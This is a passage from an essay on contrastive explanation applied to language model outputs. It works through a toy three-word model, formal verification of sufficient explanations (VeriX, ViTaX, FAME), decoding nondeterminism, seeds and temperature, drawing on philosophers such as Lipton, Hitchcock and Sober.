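A defender could also deny that explaining p means explaining everything that follows from p. Morton and Karjalainen, in *Contrastivity and indistinguishability*, discuss Descartes's explanation of why a ball that approaches a wall at 45 degrees bounces off at 45 degrees rather than 60. If the ball bounced off at 45 degrees, it didn't shatter, but Descartes didn't explain why it didn't shatter. Likewise, the altitude might explain why Johnson won without explaining why Williams didn't. Sense 1 would then give the right answer about Williams, but we would need a way to decide which consequences r explains. Morton and Karjalainen limit them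 to those that concern the foils, and they deny that contrastive explanations reduce to non-contrastive ones.

It seems better to count r as explaining p if it contributes to p, and to use the added conditions to deal with the foil. A stricter defender might say that an explanation of Johnson's victory must account for his beating every other runner, and so would serve for every foil. The altitude would then not explain his victory, because it doesn't account for his beating Williams. But it also wouldn't explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, since the core requires it to explain the victory. In the toy model, "stop" would no longer explain why the model produced "barking" rather than "walking", because it doesn't also account for the absence of "crying". The other ten senses share the core, so they would reject these explanations too.

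Gijsbers gives an example that is a problem for the core even then. A man repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand. When asked why, he answers that putting his hand in a fire would be even more painful. This might explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. Similarly, in the toy model, the logit of "barking" is 2 higher than that of "crying". This explains why greedy decoding chose "barking" rather than "crying", but not why it chose "barking", because "walking" could have had a higher logit than either.

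Hitchcock's idea of taking for granted that p or q happened would solve this problem. The core would then require r to explain p, given that one of the two happened. With this change, the altitude explains Johnson's victory given that he or Christie won, but not given that he or Williams won. The foil now affects what r has to explain, so the result is no longer Temple's view. In a 2014 post, Pruss shows how to translate requests to explain p given that p or q happened into contrastive questions and back, and says he doesn't know which is more fundamental. David-Hillel Ruben stayed closer to a plain conjunction. Gijsbers reports that Ruben read "p rather than q" as saying that p happened and that its happening prevented q. This reading doesn't distinguish Christie from Williams, because Johnson's victory prevented both of them from winning.

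### Why sense 1 lets "from" pass

Suppose we keep the core as Pruss states it, and count a word as explaining an output if it raised that output's logit. "From" adds 2 to the logit of "barking", so it explains why the toy model produced "barking". The exclusion model requires only one more fact, which is that the toy model could not also produce "crying" at the same position. "The input contains 'from'" is therefore a contrastive explanation in sense 1 of why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying". It also explains why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "walking", even though removing "from" changes none of the probabilities. Unlike the altitude, which at least favoured Johnson over Christie, "from" doesn't favour "barking" over any other output.

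Most of the added conditions exclude "from". It adds 2 to every logit, so it would have explained the output "crying" just as well if the model had produced that instead. "From" therefore fails condition 5. When fact and foil exclude each other, anything that meets condition 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 or 11 also meets condition 5 (see the table of implications), so "from" fails those conditions too.

"From" also meets the two remaining conditions, which concern probability. Condition 8 holds because "barking" is more probable than "crying" on the full input. Condition 2 requires only that "barking" be more probable than "crying" given that the input contains "from", whether or not "from" makes any difference to this. If the four combinations of "dog" and "stop" are equally common, the probabilities are 0.36 for "barking" and 0.28 for "crying".

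A defender of sense 1 may blame the account of explaining rather than sense 1 itself. If a word explains an output only when the model would have produced something else without it, "from" does not satisfy the common core. But under greedy decoding, "stop" still counts as explaining why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying", even though it favours neither word over the other.

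## Explanations that make the outcome certain

Sense 10 requires the explanans to guarantee the fact, sense 11 requires it to rule out the foil, and sense 9 requires both. "The input contains 'stop'" doesn't explain why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying" in any of these senses, because an input with "stop" can still lead to "crying".

These conditions suit models because we can sometimes prove what a program will do on every input of a certain kind. But a useless explanans can easily meet these conditions.

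### Deducing the outcome

In Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, to explain an outcome is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. This seems to fit greedy decoding well. The model's weights and the decoding rule serve as the laws, the input supplies the particular facts, and the output follows from them by arithmetic.

Lipton grants that such a deduction satisfies a real wish to see that the event had to happen, but he thinks it can still leave a contrastive question unanswered. Suppose we deduce from a rise in temperature that the mercury in a thermometer rose. This explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because we assume in the deduction that the glass stayed whole. Under Pruss's rule that an explanans can't contain what it explains, we can't assume this when the foil is broken glass.

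With a model, the same thing can happen through the choice of inputs to consider. If we consider only inputs that contain "stop", then "dog" guarantees "barking" under greedy decoding. This is a reasonable explanation of "barking" rather than "crying", since the toy model produces "crying" when "dog" is missing. But it is a poor explanation of "barking" rather than "walking", because the model never produces "walking" when "stop" is present, so our choice of inputs had already excluded it. The inputs we consider should therefore include at least one that produces the foil, since otherwise every statement rules the foil out.

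Lipton's other example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete deduction of the smoke would list many causes that the car also needs to run, so an owner who removed one of them might only disable the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to help with the repair. If the conclusion of a valid deduction had been false, at least one premise would have been false too, but the deduction doesn't show which. Similarly, we can deduce "barking" from the toy model's coefficients and its three input words, but this doesn't show someone who wanted "walking" that the word to remove is "stop".

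### Why a complete description explains too little

If a model's arithmetic is repeatable, its weights, full input, decoding method and seed together determine its output, even when that output is sampled. So every output has an explanation in senses 9, 10 and 11, and the same explanation works whichever foil we choose. We can check this explanation by running the program again.

An entailment is informative when the explanans is small and covers many inputs, whereas a complete description of an input covers only that input. "The input contains 'dog' and 'stop'" covers two inputs to the toy model, but with a real vocabulary it would cover a huge number of sentences, most of them untested. The claim must also state the range of inputs it applies to, because two words that guarantee an output for ten-word questions may not do so for whole documents.

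"The input contains 'dog' and 'stop'" entails nothing about the output without a description of the model. From here on, we treat the model and the decoding method as part of the background, and "guarantees" means that no input in the range is an exception.

### Sufficient explanations and minimal change sets

Computer scientists make this idea precise with the *sufficient explanation* of an output, a set of input features that, held at their actual values, guarantees the output over the stated range. The set must be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call this an abductive explanation and treat it as an answer to "why this output?"

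They pair it with a *minimal change set*, which answers "why not another output?" This is a minimal set of features that, if altered while the others stay fixed, can change the output. Formal work calls such a set a "contrastive explanation", but it isn't one in senses 9 to 11, because it shows how the output could have been different and doesn't guarantee the actual output.

For the toy model's full input under greedy decoding, the only sufficient explanation is {dog, stop}. Removing either word changes the output, so the minimal change sets are {dog} and {stop}. The word "from" appears in none of these sets.

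Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the two kinds of set determine each other. Every sufficient explanation is a *minimal hitting set* of the minimal change sets, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of them. Likewise, every minimal change set is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient explanations. To see why, suppose a set of fixed features shares nothing with some change set. We can then change the output by altering only the features in that change set, so the fixed features don't guarantee the output. Conversely, if a set of fixed features doesn't guarantee the output, some input agrees with the original on all of them but gives a different output. The features on which the two inputs differ must include a minimal change set, which shares nothing with the fixed features.

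The result is useful even for small models. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for anything long and "reads" for anything short, unless the short item follows up an old thread and has an unknown author. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, "reads" has two sufficient explanations, {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. After inspecting the tree, Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the first is the only one, but the tree also predicts "reads" for every short item by a known author. Both explanations are easy to find from the minimal change sets, {length} and {thread, author}, because a sufficient explanation must contain the length and either of the other two.

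A single output of a larger model can have many sufficient explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models made of many small decision trees, trained on six public datasets. On the dataset called German, the average prediction had 59 sufficient explanations and 67 minimal change sets. Reporting one sufficient explanation therefore doesn't show that the features it leaves out are irrelevant, because they may belong to another. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the same pairing still supports methods for listing both kinds of set.

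### Ruling out one foil

Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only why the model produced this output and not *any* other, so it doesn't directly cover a named foil. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) calls it a simple adaptation to consider only change sets that lead to a particular output. For the toy model's full input, the only minimal set that can change the output to "crying" is {dog}, and the only one that can change it to "walking" is {stop}. Neither matches the sufficient explanation, {dog, stop}.

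If we relabel the toy model's outputs as "crying" and "anything else", the theorem applies again and pairs the changes that lead to "crying" with the smallest sets of words that rule "crying" out. So when a question names a foil, the counterpart of a change set is a weaker explanans that meets condition 11 but needn't guarantee the fact.

The logit of "barking" is 2 higher than that of "crying" whenever "dog" is present, and at least 0.5 higher than that of "walking" whenever "stop" is present. Both margins hold for every value of the other inputs, so all the entries in this table are proved.

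| The input contains | Guarantees "barking" | Rules out "crying" | Rules out "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "stop" | yes | yes | yes |
| "dog" | no | yes | no |
| "stop" | no | no | yes |
| "from" | no | no | no |

"Dog" and "stop" together meet conditions 9, 10 and 11 with either foil. "Stop" alone meets only condition 11, and only with "walking" as the foil. "Dog" alone meets condition 11 only with "crying" as the foil. These results match the intuitive answers to the two questions, unlike those from sense 1.

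Conditions 9 and 10 are equivalent here because the fact and foil exclude each other, but they can differ when the fact and foil are compatible. Suppose we ask why the toy model produced "barking" for the full input rather than for an input with only "stop". The explanans that the full input contains "dog" and "stop" guarantees the fact but does not determine what the model produced for the other input, so it meets condition 10 but fails conditions 9 and 11. If we add that the other input lacks "dog", the explanans meets all three.

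### How a solver proves a guarantee

The toy model has eight possible inputs, so we could try them all. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with many possible shades of grey, so nobody can try every picture. But a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, can sometimes prove that no exception exists.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a solver to find sufficient explanations for image networks. It goes through the pixels one at a time and keeps a list of those shown to be irrelevant. At each pixel, the solver checks whether the output could change if this pixel and all those on the list varied by up to a chosen amount, ε, while every other pixel stayed the same. If the solver proves that the output could not change, the pixel joins the list. If it finds an image with a different output, the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

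We can apply the same procedure to the toy model by letting each word be present or absent. If only "from" may vary, the output is always "barking", so "from" is irrelevant. If "from" and "dog" may vary, the model can produce "crying", so "dog" stays in the explanation. If "from" and "stop" may vary, it can produce "walking", so "stop" stays too. The resulting explanation is {dog, stop}, and each word comes with an example of another output the model could produce if that word were not fixed.

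VeriX also gives an example for each pixel it keeps, so it can show which pixels help exclude which digits. For a picture of a "1", Wu and colleagues separately mark the pixels that led to "8", "5" and "2" when altered. Many of these pixels are in the black background, because a white stroke there would turn the "1" into another digit.

The procedure is slow because it needs one check for each pixel, and each check is an NP-complete problem when the network is piecewise linear (built from weighted sums and simple on–off switches). Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. VeriX took an average of 175 seconds to explain a handwritten digit and 854 seconds to explain a traffic sign, with explanations of about 181 and 357 pixels. If a check takes too long, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, so the guarantee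 is still sound but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

What the extra time buys is a guarantee without exceptions. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a much faster method that looks for features that are almost sufficient. They kept each Anchors explanation fixed and replaced the rest of the picture with parts of other pictures from the same dataset. After 1,000 replacements for each picture, only 37 of 100 explanations for digits had held every time, and only 15 of 100 for traffic signs. (This is a harsher test than the one VeriX has to pass, since VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 5 per cent for the digits and 0.5 per cent for the signs.)

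A later version, VeriX+, is faster, mainly because it tests pixels in batches. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average time for one digit network fell from 439 to 42 seconds. For one traffic-sign network, it fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds, and the average explanation shrank from 569 pixels to 356.

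VeriX+ also shows how the amount of computation depends on the question. It guarantees the fact by using the solver to check separately whether each rival output's logit can exceed the fact's. This takes nine proofs for a digit network and would take 99,999 for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A single proof is enough to rule out one foil. That proof establishes more than condition 11 requires, because a foil can also lose to some third output. So when someone names a foil, verification can become more relevant and take much less computation.

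In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) build ViTaX, a system that explains a classification against a named foil. They argue that mistaking a "Stop" sign for "60 kph" is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "No Passing", so the solver's time should go to the more dangerous mistake. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "Stop" and "60 kph". It then looks for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by ε without the score for "60 kph" reaching the score for "Stop".

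ViTaX highlights the pixels that may vary, whereas a VeriX explanation highlights those that must stay the same. A ViTaX result guarantees, for example, that "Stop" still scores higher than "60 kph" if the highlighted pixels change a little and all the others stay fixed. To get an explanans that meets condition 11, we would have to cite those other pixels, which may be most of the picture. The proof also does not rule out some other sign scoring higher than "Stop".

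### Larger networks and transformers

To handle larger networks, researchers give up some precision but keep the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any explanation sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. The explanation may contain unnecessary features at first, but it shrinks as the method restores detail to the small network.

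*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses easily calculated lower and upper bounds on each logit. If the lower bound on the fact's logit exceeds the upper bound on every rival's, the fact's logit is also the highest in the real network. The bounds also let FAME discard many features at once, which requires care because two features may each be irrelevant when the other is fixed, yet change the output when both vary. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common image-recognition design, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where they say exact methods become intractable.

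That ResNet is still very different from a language model. Language models are transformers, which multiply internal values by one another and apply softmax inside the network as well as at the end. This means they are not piecewise linear, and the exact solving methods described above don't apply to them directly. None of the networks in these experiments was a transformer.

When the range is a finite list of sentences, a simpler proof is to run the model on all of them. If one word can take any of 1,000 values, this takes 1,000 runs, which is easy, but if four words can, it takes a trillion. So we might prove that "dog" and "stop" guarantee "barking" over a list of a few thousand sentences, but not for English in general.

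### Small numerical changes and meaningful ones

A solver's guarantee depends on the size of the changes it covers. Wu and colleagues found that every pixel in one picture of a "0" was irrelevant if pixels could change by only 1 per cent, because no change of that size affected the output. With larger changes, more pixels became necessary. They let the user choose the maximum change, ε, and provide a coloured map showing how the explanation grows as ε increases.

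The toy model gives a more extreme example if each input can take any value from 0 to 1, as the brightness of a pixel can. Each word has the value 1 in the full input, and the values of words outside the explanation may fall by up to ε. The table gives the sufficient explanations of "barking" for four values of ε.

| ε | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none of the words needs to be fixed |
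| 0.6 | {dog}, or alternatively {stop} |
| 0.7 | {dog} |
| 1 | {dog, stop} |

Each row is a correct theorem about the same model and input, but only the last is about sentences, because a sentence can't contain 60 per cent of the word "dog". A reader might conclude from the row for 0.4 that the output is secure, although removing either of two words would change it.

This problem arises in language models, which convert each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A solver could let those numbers vary slightly, but the small region around "dog" may contain no other word. A proof about that region would then be valid but apply only to the original sentence. La Malfa and colleagues (2021) avoided this by letting each word change to one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, which limits the range to real words.

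With pictures, the gap is smaller but still important. Wu and colleagues suggest that changes of 5 per cent cover modest differences in brightness caused by the weather. They don't cover a sticker on a traffic sign, which changes a few pixels greatly, or a view from the side, which moves the whole image. If the foil is "60 kph" and the worry is vandalism, a proof about brightness doesn't rule out that the model would classify a vandalised sign as "60 kph". A very large ε would cover these cases, but it would also cover a vast number of meaningless pictures, and the explanation might have to include nearly every pixel to exclude them.

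### Whether greedy decoding is deterministic

All these proofs assume that the network always gives the same output for the same input. The batching effect described earlier can violate that assumption, even under greedy decoding.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion parameters. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, which ran through Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

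Suppose we ask why one of the 992 replies said "Queens" rather than "New York City". The weights and the prompt were the same for the other 8 replies, so no statement about the weights and prompt alone can meet condition 9, 10 or 11. To meet one of them, an explanans would have to describe how the server did the arithmetic on that occasion. A seed would not help because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, it controls the random draws and not the rounding.

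Later studies confirm the effect but differ on how common it appears to be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on the smaller Qwen3-8B. In a batch of 8, the output matched that of the prompt run alone until token 58, and in batches of 32 and 128 it matched throughout. Because the test used only one prompt, it can't establish how often the effect occurs.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a broader test by Yuan and colleagues (2025), which covered 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Scores on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent. For models that reason at length before answering, outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

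Even with the effect of batch size removed, the Thinking Machines software gives results that depend on the type of chip, according to the same 2026 paper. Results also depend on numerical precision, the number of digits the computer keeps. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a way to bring outputs at different precisions closer together, but doesn't guarantee they will be identical.

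Rounding differences are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are close. A proof can allow for this by showing that the fact's logit exceeds the foil's by a margin too large for rounding to erase. In the toy model, "dog" and "stop" together keep "barking" at least 1.5 ahead of both alternatives, which is far more than rounding could erase. A longer reply is harder to guarantee, because it needs such a margin at every token, and one changed token alters the input for all the tokens after it.

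## Explanations that make the fact likelier than the foil

When a model samples its output, the words in its input guarantee very little about that output. Senses 2 and 8 require only that p be more probable than q. In sense 2, p must be more probable given r, and in sense 8, given everything that comes before p in the order of explanation.

Neither sense sets a minimum for the probability of p, which is convenient for language models because the most likely of 100,000 tokens can easily have a probability below 0.5. Hempel at first held that a statistical explanation must make the outcome almost certain. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon disagreed. In one of their examples, retold by Gijsbers, two brown-eyed parents who each carry the gene for blue eyes have a brown-eyed child with probability 0.75 and a blue-eyed child with probability 0.25. Jeffrey and Salmon thought that we understand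 either outcome equally well, and Hempel later dropped his requirement. In sense 2, the parents' genes explain why a child has brown eyes rather than blue, but not why a child has blue eyes rather than brown.

### Lewis's compromise about chance

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis notes that we readily explain events we take to be matters of chance, even though it seems essential to chance that one thing happens rather than another for no reason. He reconciles the two by distinguishing the question "Why did this happen?", which we can answer by citing the event's causes, since chance events have causes, from "Why did this happen rather than that?" Answering the second question requires a difference between the event's causal history and the one the alternative would have had. If a chance process could have gone either way, the two histories are the same, so the second question has no answer.

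Lewis adds that this holds whatever the probabilities. If we treat the toy model's random draw as a matter of chance, his view implies that nothing explains why the model sampled "barking" rather than "crying" on the full input, even though "barking" was more than seven times as likely. The full input does explain this contrast in sense 2.

### Hitchcock's objection

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of position an untenable compromise. Pieced together from the account that Gijsbers gives, his argument has four steps:

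1. We can explain at least some chance events. Hitchcock takes this as common ground with Lewis.
2. We explain a chance event by giving information that is relevant to it, and a good model of relevance is that the information changes the event's probability.
3. As noted earlier, Hitchcock thinks that "rather than q" only takes for granted that p or q happened. The information must therefore still be relevant to p on that assumption.
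4. The assumption need not make p certain, so information can still change p's probability.

It follows that if chance events have explanations, then some contrasts between chance outcomes have explanations too.

Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, writes the test of relevance as a formula. Leaving the background assumptions unstated, r is relevant to why p rather than q when

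P(p | r and (p or q)) ≠ P(p | p or q).

Suppose every input to the toy model contains "stop" and "from", and half also contain "dog". Given that the model sampled either "barking" or "crying", the probability that it sampled "barking" is 0.57. If we learn that the input contained "dog", that probability rises to 0.88. So "dog" is relevant to the contrast, although no input guarantees "barking".

In one of Hitchcock's examples, a photon (a particle of light) passes through a polarising filter. Someone who believed the filter was set to block it asks why it passed rather than being absorbed. We tell her that the filter was in fact set very close to the angle that lets such photons through. Hitchcock thinks this answers her question, although the photon could still have been absorbed. In another example, Lewis visits Monash University rather than Uppsala because only Monash invited him and he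 never goes anywhere uninvited. This seems a good explanation, although he might have stayed at home.

Gijsbers replies that the second example involves no chance in the relevant sense. The question assumes that Lewis went to one of the two places, and given that assumption, the invitation determines which one. He says the angle explains why it was possible, and indeed likely, for the photon to pass, but not why it passed. He thinks that no undetermined event has an explanation. Neptunium-229 has a half-life of four minutes, so physics can explain why an atom of it had a 75 per cent chance of decaying within eight minutes. But he thinks physics can't explain why the atom decayed after 6 minutes and 22 seconds, or even why it decayed within a hundred years.

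Gijsbers can therefore agree with Hitchcock that Lewis's middle position is unstable, but draw the opposite conclusion. On his view, the toy model's input explains why "barking" had a probability of 0.736, but not why the model sampled it. The claim about the probability is easy to verify because it follows from the input by arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the question people usually ask.

Another defence of contrastive explanation under chance comes from the literature on free will, where some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for a choice that lacks a contrastive explanation. Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, reports Hitchcock's distinction between different histories and different causes. Someone who wavers between two options has the reasons for both, whichever she chooses, so the histories don't differ. But the causes do, because the reasons for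 the option she chooses cause her choice. Similarly, "dog" is in the toy model's input whichever token the program draws, but it adds 3 to the logit of "barking" and nothing to that of "crying", so it contributes to the outcome only if the program draws "barking". Elzein notes that a stricter condition of Lipton's blocks this defence when the rival reasons are similarly strong.

Percival (1999) argues in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that an event whose chance was fixed beforehand happens, in a sense, for no reason, even if it has a substantial explanation. This position may explain why the dispute persists. A sampled token is an event of this kind, because the model fixes the probabilities before the draw and, once they are fixed, nothing in the prompt affects which token is selected.

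### Raising a probability without favouring the outcome

Sober accepts contrastive explanations of chance outcomes but thinks relevance is too weak a requirement. Given that either p or q happened, anything that raises the probability of one lowers that of the other by the same amount. In the example above, "dog" raises "barking" from 0.57 to 0.88 and lowers "crying" from 0.43 to 0.12. If the model had sampled "crying", "dog" would have been just as relevant to why it produced "crying" rather than "barking". That seems wrong, since "crying" is less likely than "barking" given "dog".

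Requiring r to raise the probability of p doesn't solve the problem. Suppose you toss a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but it doesn't explain why you got heads rather than tails. Sober therefore requires r to make p more probable than q (condition 2) and to describe causes both of p and of q's not happening. He understands causes, roughly, as things that raise the probability of their effects when we intervene to bring the causes about.

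This causal requirement improves on condition 2 alone, which even "from" meets. "From" changes none of the toy model's probabilities, so it causes neither the presence of "barking" nor the absence of "crying". "Stop" also fails to explain "barking" rather than "crying", because adding it to an input with "dog" raises the probability of "crying" from 0.049 to 0.100. "Dog" passes because adding it to an input with "stop" raises the probability of "barking" from 0.231 to 0.736 and lowers that of "crying" from 0.629 to 0.100. If the foil is "walking", "stop" passes and "dog" fails, as they should.

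On Sober's account, the less likely outcome often has no contrastive explanation. He imagines drawing a ball 1,000 times from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest red, and getting 205 green balls. The contents of the urn explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. They do explain why a ball was green rather than purple.

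We can count contrasts for the toy model in the same way. In 1,000 samples on the full input, we expect about 736 of "barking", 164 of "walking" and 100 of "crying". Each sample has two foils, which makes 2,000 contrasts. "Barking" is more probable than both its foils, "walking" is more probable than one, and "crying" is more probable than neither, so the fact is more probable than the foil in about 1,636 of the 2,000 contrasts.

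Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that the set-up of a chance process explains its outcome, however unlikely the outcome was, and that the chances explain only why the set-up does so. But they distinguish explaining why an outcome happened rather than not happening from explaining why it happened rather than another outcome. They think that only high chances can plausibly explain why it happened rather than another, and that when the chance is low this often has no explanation. I find the distinction hard to apply to a language model. The program always selects some token, so if it doesn't select "crying" it selects another token, and the probability of that on the full input is 0.9.

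### Pruss's loaded coin

Heads and tails can't each be more probable than the other. Pruss shows that this doesn't mean every chance set-up must have an outcome with no explanation in sense 2, because heads and tails can have different explanations.

In his example, Bob picks a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and loads a coin so that this number is its chance of landing heads. He picks 0.8, and Alice tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the explanation is that the coin had a 0.8 chance of heads, which makes heads more probable than tails. If it lands tails, the explanation is that the coin had *at least* a 0.2 chance of tails. This statement is true and allows any chance of tails from 0.2 to 1. These chances average 0.6, so given this statement alone, tails is more probable than heads.

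The same method works however the coin is loaded. If the chance of tails is t, the statement that it is at least t gives tails an average probability of (1 + t)/2, which is more than a half.

The explanation of tails succeeds only because it omits the exact chance of tails, 0.2. Including that chance makes tails the less probable outcome. Sense 8 doesn't allow the omission because Bob chose 0.8 before the toss, so condition 8 fails for tails.

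Suppose the toy model samples "crying" on the full input, and someone explains this by saying that the input contains "stop". If only a tenth of the inputs with "stop" also contain "dog", then the probability of "crying" given this explanation is 0.58 and that of "barking" is 0.28. The explanation therefore meets condition 2. It cites a word that did favor "crying", adding 1 to its logit, but it omits "dog", which made "barking" more than seven times as likely as "crying".

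### When the explanans is only part of the input

If the explanans is the complete input, we can compute the probabilities exactly and check whether condition 2 holds. If it is only part of the input, the probabilities depend on how the rest of the input varies. The table gives the probabilities for the toy model when the explanans is "the input contains 'dog'".

| Share of inputs with "dog" that also have "stop" | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" |
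|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| Half | 0.548 | 0.074 | 0.378 |
| A tenth | 0.397 | 0.054 | 0.549 |
| None | 0.359 | 0.049 | 0.592 |

If half of these inputs contain "stop", as in the earlier example, "dog" makes "barking" more probable than "walking". If only a tenth do, "dog" makes "walking" more probable than "barking". The switch comes at about 29 per cent. We have changed only our assumption about other inputs, while keeping the same model and the same input to explain.

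Hempel met this problem in statistical explanations of particular events. *Models of Scientific Explanation* (Sutton, 2005) illustrates it with invented figures. Someone infected with the malaria parasite has a 90 per cent chance of developing malaria, but only a 5 per cent chance if he has also inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent. If he falls ill, the infection seems to explain why, and if he stays well, the infection together with the gene seems to explain why. Hempel therefore required an explanation to take account of every known fact that would change the probability. Lewis objects that an explanation could then be correct only because we didn't know some relevant fact.

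Sense 8 avoids this objection because it refers to everything that comes before the outcome, not just what we know. Doctors can seldom apply such a condition, but someone who has a model's weights, complete input and decoding settings has everything except the random draw.

People still want explanations that mention only part of the input, because a complete prompt may run to thousands of words. To assess such an explanation in sense 2, they must choose a range of other inputs and say how common each is. They might use the prompts that a company's customers send, the model's training text, or a list of sentences in which every combination is equally common. These distributions can give different answers, and nothing in the model makes one of them correct, so people have to stipulate which to use. They can then estimate the probabilities from a sample of inputs.

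In every row of the table, "barking" is more probable than "crying", so it is also more probable on average for any mixture of the rows. We can therefore prove that "dog" makes "barking" more probable than "crying" without choosing a distribution. For the same reason, a solver's proof that one logit exceeds another over a whole range of inputs remains useful when the program samples. It no longer rules out the foil, but it shows that condition 2 holds for every distribution over that range.

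### The seed as an explanation

Suppose again that the toy model samples "crying" on the full input. The input doesn't explain this in sense 2 for either foil, because both foils were more probable. But the input and the seed together do explain it, since they guarantee the output. For example, if the program orders the outputs as barking, crying, walking, then draws from 0.736 to 0.836 produce "crying", so a seed that gives a draw of 0.8 guarantees it.

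Sober proves that a true deterministic theory of a finite set of outcomes explains every contrast between what happened and what didn't, and that a true probabilistic theory never explains more. So the seed explains all 2,000 contrasts in 1,000 samples, including those where the fact was "crying". But this takes 1,000 accounts, one for each draw, while a single set of probabilities covers every sample. Sober counts both detail and unity as virtues of an explanation, so he wouldn't conclude that the seed always explains better.

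The seed is also usually irrelevant to what people want to know. Elzein makes a similar point about choices. If someone tampers with Niyah's brain and forces her to choose one option, her choice has a contrastive explanation, but one unrelated to her reasons. Even without tampering, physical laws might determine a difficult choice that nothing in the person's character or motives settles. Knowing that the seed was 7 likewise doesn't explain how the model responds to "dog" or "stop". But the seed might still be the right answer for an engineer asking why two servers produced different text from the same prompt.

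Whether an explanation meets condition 8 of sense 8 can depend on whether the seed comes before the output in the order of explanation. If it does, every sampled output has probability 1 given everything before it, so condition 8 holds for every fact and foil. If it doesn't, condition 8 fails when the fact is "crying" and the foil is "barking".

I think the seed comes before the output, even though it is arbitrary and uninteresting, because the program uses it to select the token and changing it can change the token. Someone who wants sense 8 to distinguish likely outputs from unlikely ones should therefore explicitly restrict it to the weights, the input and the decoding settings. This restriction is reasonable. Sober assumes that objective probabilities between 0 and 1 are compatible with underlying determinism, and Hicks and Wilson are sympathetic to the idea that chances exist at many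 levels of description. On these views, the probability of "crying" can be 0.1 for the model and 1 for the program that runs it.

Often nobody has recorded the seed. When a process is deterministic but some factors are unknown, Gijsbers proposes explaining the outcome by stating only that such a factor exists. For example, Jones developed paresis because he had untreated syphilis and some further property that, together with syphilis, always leads to paresis. Similarly, the model produced "crying" because it received this input and its random-number generator was in some state that, with this input, leads to "crying". We know this without knowing the state. But Gijsbers accepts that the less specific such a statement is, the less we understand, and that "something determined it" gives no understanding.

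### Pseudo-random and physical randomness

Railton (1978) loosely defines a system as deterministic if its state at one moment is compatible with only one state at every other moment. An indeterministic system can still be lawful if a complete description of its state, together with the laws, entails a probability distribution. Programmers call the numbers from a seeded generator *pseudo-random* because the generator is deterministic. A program could instead take its numbers from a physical process such as radioactive decay, which is indeterministic on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics.

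If radioactive decay supplies the number 0.8, the program still produces "crying" because of that number, and we could record the number and repeat the selection. The number therefore comes before the token in the order of explanation, just as a seed does, and condition 8 still holds for the token. If a seeded generator had supplied the number, we could explain why it was 0.8 rather than 0.3 by running the generator again. But nothing earlier determines a number supplied by radioactive decay, so the dispute between Lewis and Hitchcock applies to the number instead of the token.

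### What temperature changes

Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature never changes their order. So if the explanans is the complete input, the temperature can't change whether p is more probable than q, only by how much. On the toy model's full input, the odds of "barking" against "crying" are 7.4 to 1 at temperature 1, about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 2.7 to 1 at temperature 2.

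People sometimes blame a strange output on a high temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the probability of "crying", from 0.10 to 0.20, so by Hitchcock's test the temperature is relevant to why the model produced "crying" rather than "barking". It doesn't explain that contrast in sense 2, because "barking" is more probable at any temperature. It does explain why unlikely outputs are more common than usual. This resembles Sober's fair coin, which raised the probability of heads without making heads likelier than tails.

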